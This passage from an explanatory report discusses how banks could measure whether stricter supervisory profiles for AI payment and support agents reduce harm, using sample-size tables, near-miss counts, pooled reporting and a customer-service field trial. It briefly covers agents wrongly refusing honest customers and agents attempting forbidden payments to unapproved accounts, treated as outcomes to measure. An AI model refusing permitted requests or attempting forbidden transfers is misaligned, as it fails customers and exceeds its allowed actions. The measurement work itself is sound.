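| Change the bank wants to detect | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| Blocked attempts at a forbidden action fall from 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
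| Serious errors fall from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 | 47,000 |
| Serious errors fall from 1 to 0.5 per 10,000 | 470,000 |

In the last row, the expected number of serious errors is about 47 in one group and 24 in the other. At 500 cases a day per group, the study would take more than two and a half years. The vendor would almost certainly replace the model during that time, so the results would be about an agent the bank no longer uses. Assigning teams instead of single cases to each group would increase the number of cases needed.

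Auditing every case would also be impractical, because two groups of 470,000 cases at six minutes each would take 94,000 hours. The bank would therefore have to wait for serious errors to be discovered without an audit, which would reintroduce surveillance bias if one group had better logs.

A bank can measure the common side effects of a profile far more easily than its effect on the rare disasters it may have been written to prevent. If a study finds more wrongful refusals and no change in serious errors, it may have been too small to detect a benefit, so it isn't evidence that the profile has failed or succeeded. A bank may reasonably prohibit large transfers by the agent without such a study, since a clerk can easily make them instead. The case is weaker for a rule that also makes the agent refuse hundreds of honest customers.

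### Near misses and pooled reports

A *near miss* is an error that does no harm because someone or something stops it in time. Near misses are more common than serious errors, so a firm can start learning from them after handling fewer cases. Similarly, *The health disparities cancer collaborative* reports that about 3 in 1,000 screening mammograms detect a breast cancer, while about 1 in 10 are abnormal. A small clinic may find no cancers in a given period, but it can still measure whether it follows up abnormal results promptly.

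For a payments agent, the firm could count near misses, such as blocked attempts to send money to an unapproved account. If the profile cuts these from 1% to 0.5% of cases, about 4,700 cases per group would probably be enough to detect the drop. But near misses are useful only if they have a stable relationship to real harm. A new software block turns payments that would have gone out into near misses, so the count can rise because the profile works. The firm should therefore count all attempts, blocked or not, and separately count those that succeed.

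Near misses are also a poor way to find displacement. Software records what the agent tried to do, but nobody logs the wrong payment that a phone clerk almost made. If the bank relied on near misses alone, it would know almost nothing about harm that might have moved from the agent to elsewhere.

Pooling data gives larger samples. If twenty banks each contributed 25,000 cases per group, they would have 500,000 per group, just over the number needed in the last row of the table. They would have to define a serious error in the same way and report how many cases each agent had handled. An agent that only drafts payments shouldn't be grouped with one that sends them, and the common vocabulary that Hsu and colleagues propose could help the banks match similar deployments.

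Incomplete reporting can undo the advantage of a large pool. Some health centres in the cancer collaborative didn't supply data on every step of care, which made general conclusions unreliable. Banks have a stronger reason to leave out errors, since a bank that looks hard for them and reports them honestly could appear to have the worst agent. They would have less reason to do so if they reported to a trusted body that didn't publish their names. Shared reports could also reveal problems no single bank can see, such as a forged invoice that one bank rejects and another pays the next day.

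### What field studies have tested

No published field study appears to have tested whether a supervisory profile reduces total harm in customer support, legal work or finance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people supervise these systems in real work. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes that the industry still needs evidence on where human checks catch serious problems and where they only add delay.

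The closest study is the Taobao trial, in which 302 workers supervised an agent and 345 handled all their chats themselves. The agent could handle only standard requests, which made up about 6% of the 680,676 chats in the analysis. Wang and colleagues compared the two groups before and after the agent was introduced.

| Chats | Length | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers who returned with the same problem |
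|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests, which the agent could take | Shorter | 0.41 lower | No clear change |
| Other requests, which people handled | Slightly shorter | 0.09 higher | No clear change |
| All chats | About 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

Overall, service became a little faster and its measured quality stayed about the same. But customers with standard requests were less satisfied, while those with other requests were slightly more satisfied, apparently because workers switched away from their chats less often. Alibaba would have missed both changes if it had looked only at the average, and would have missed the benefit to the much larger second group if it had looked only at the agent's chats. Comparing the two kinds of chat would have overstated the agent's effect on ratings, at about 0.50 points instead of 0.41.

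The trial compared a supervised agent with no agent, so it can't show whether stricter supervision would have been better. Only 17% of chats received a rating, and the agent dates from 2024. Nobody measured wrong refunds or disclosures of private data.

A bank could test the profile in the harm account more directly. It could give 20 randomly chosen teams the stricter profile and leave 20 with the old one. Each team would have its own reviewers, and each group of 20 would have its own phone line. Auditors would judge about 130 random claims from each team without knowing which profile applied. If ρ is 0.01, that is enough to detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 4%. At six minutes each, the 5,200 audits would take about 520 hours.

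A law firm would find such a trial harder, because it may have only a few teams and its cases can last for years. It could still have lawyers audit finished research without knowing which profile applied, and record how long clients waited. In financial-crime work, the bank often never learns which closed alerts were really suspicious, so a trial there could only roughly estimate missed crimes, though it could measure delays and unnecessary questions to customers.
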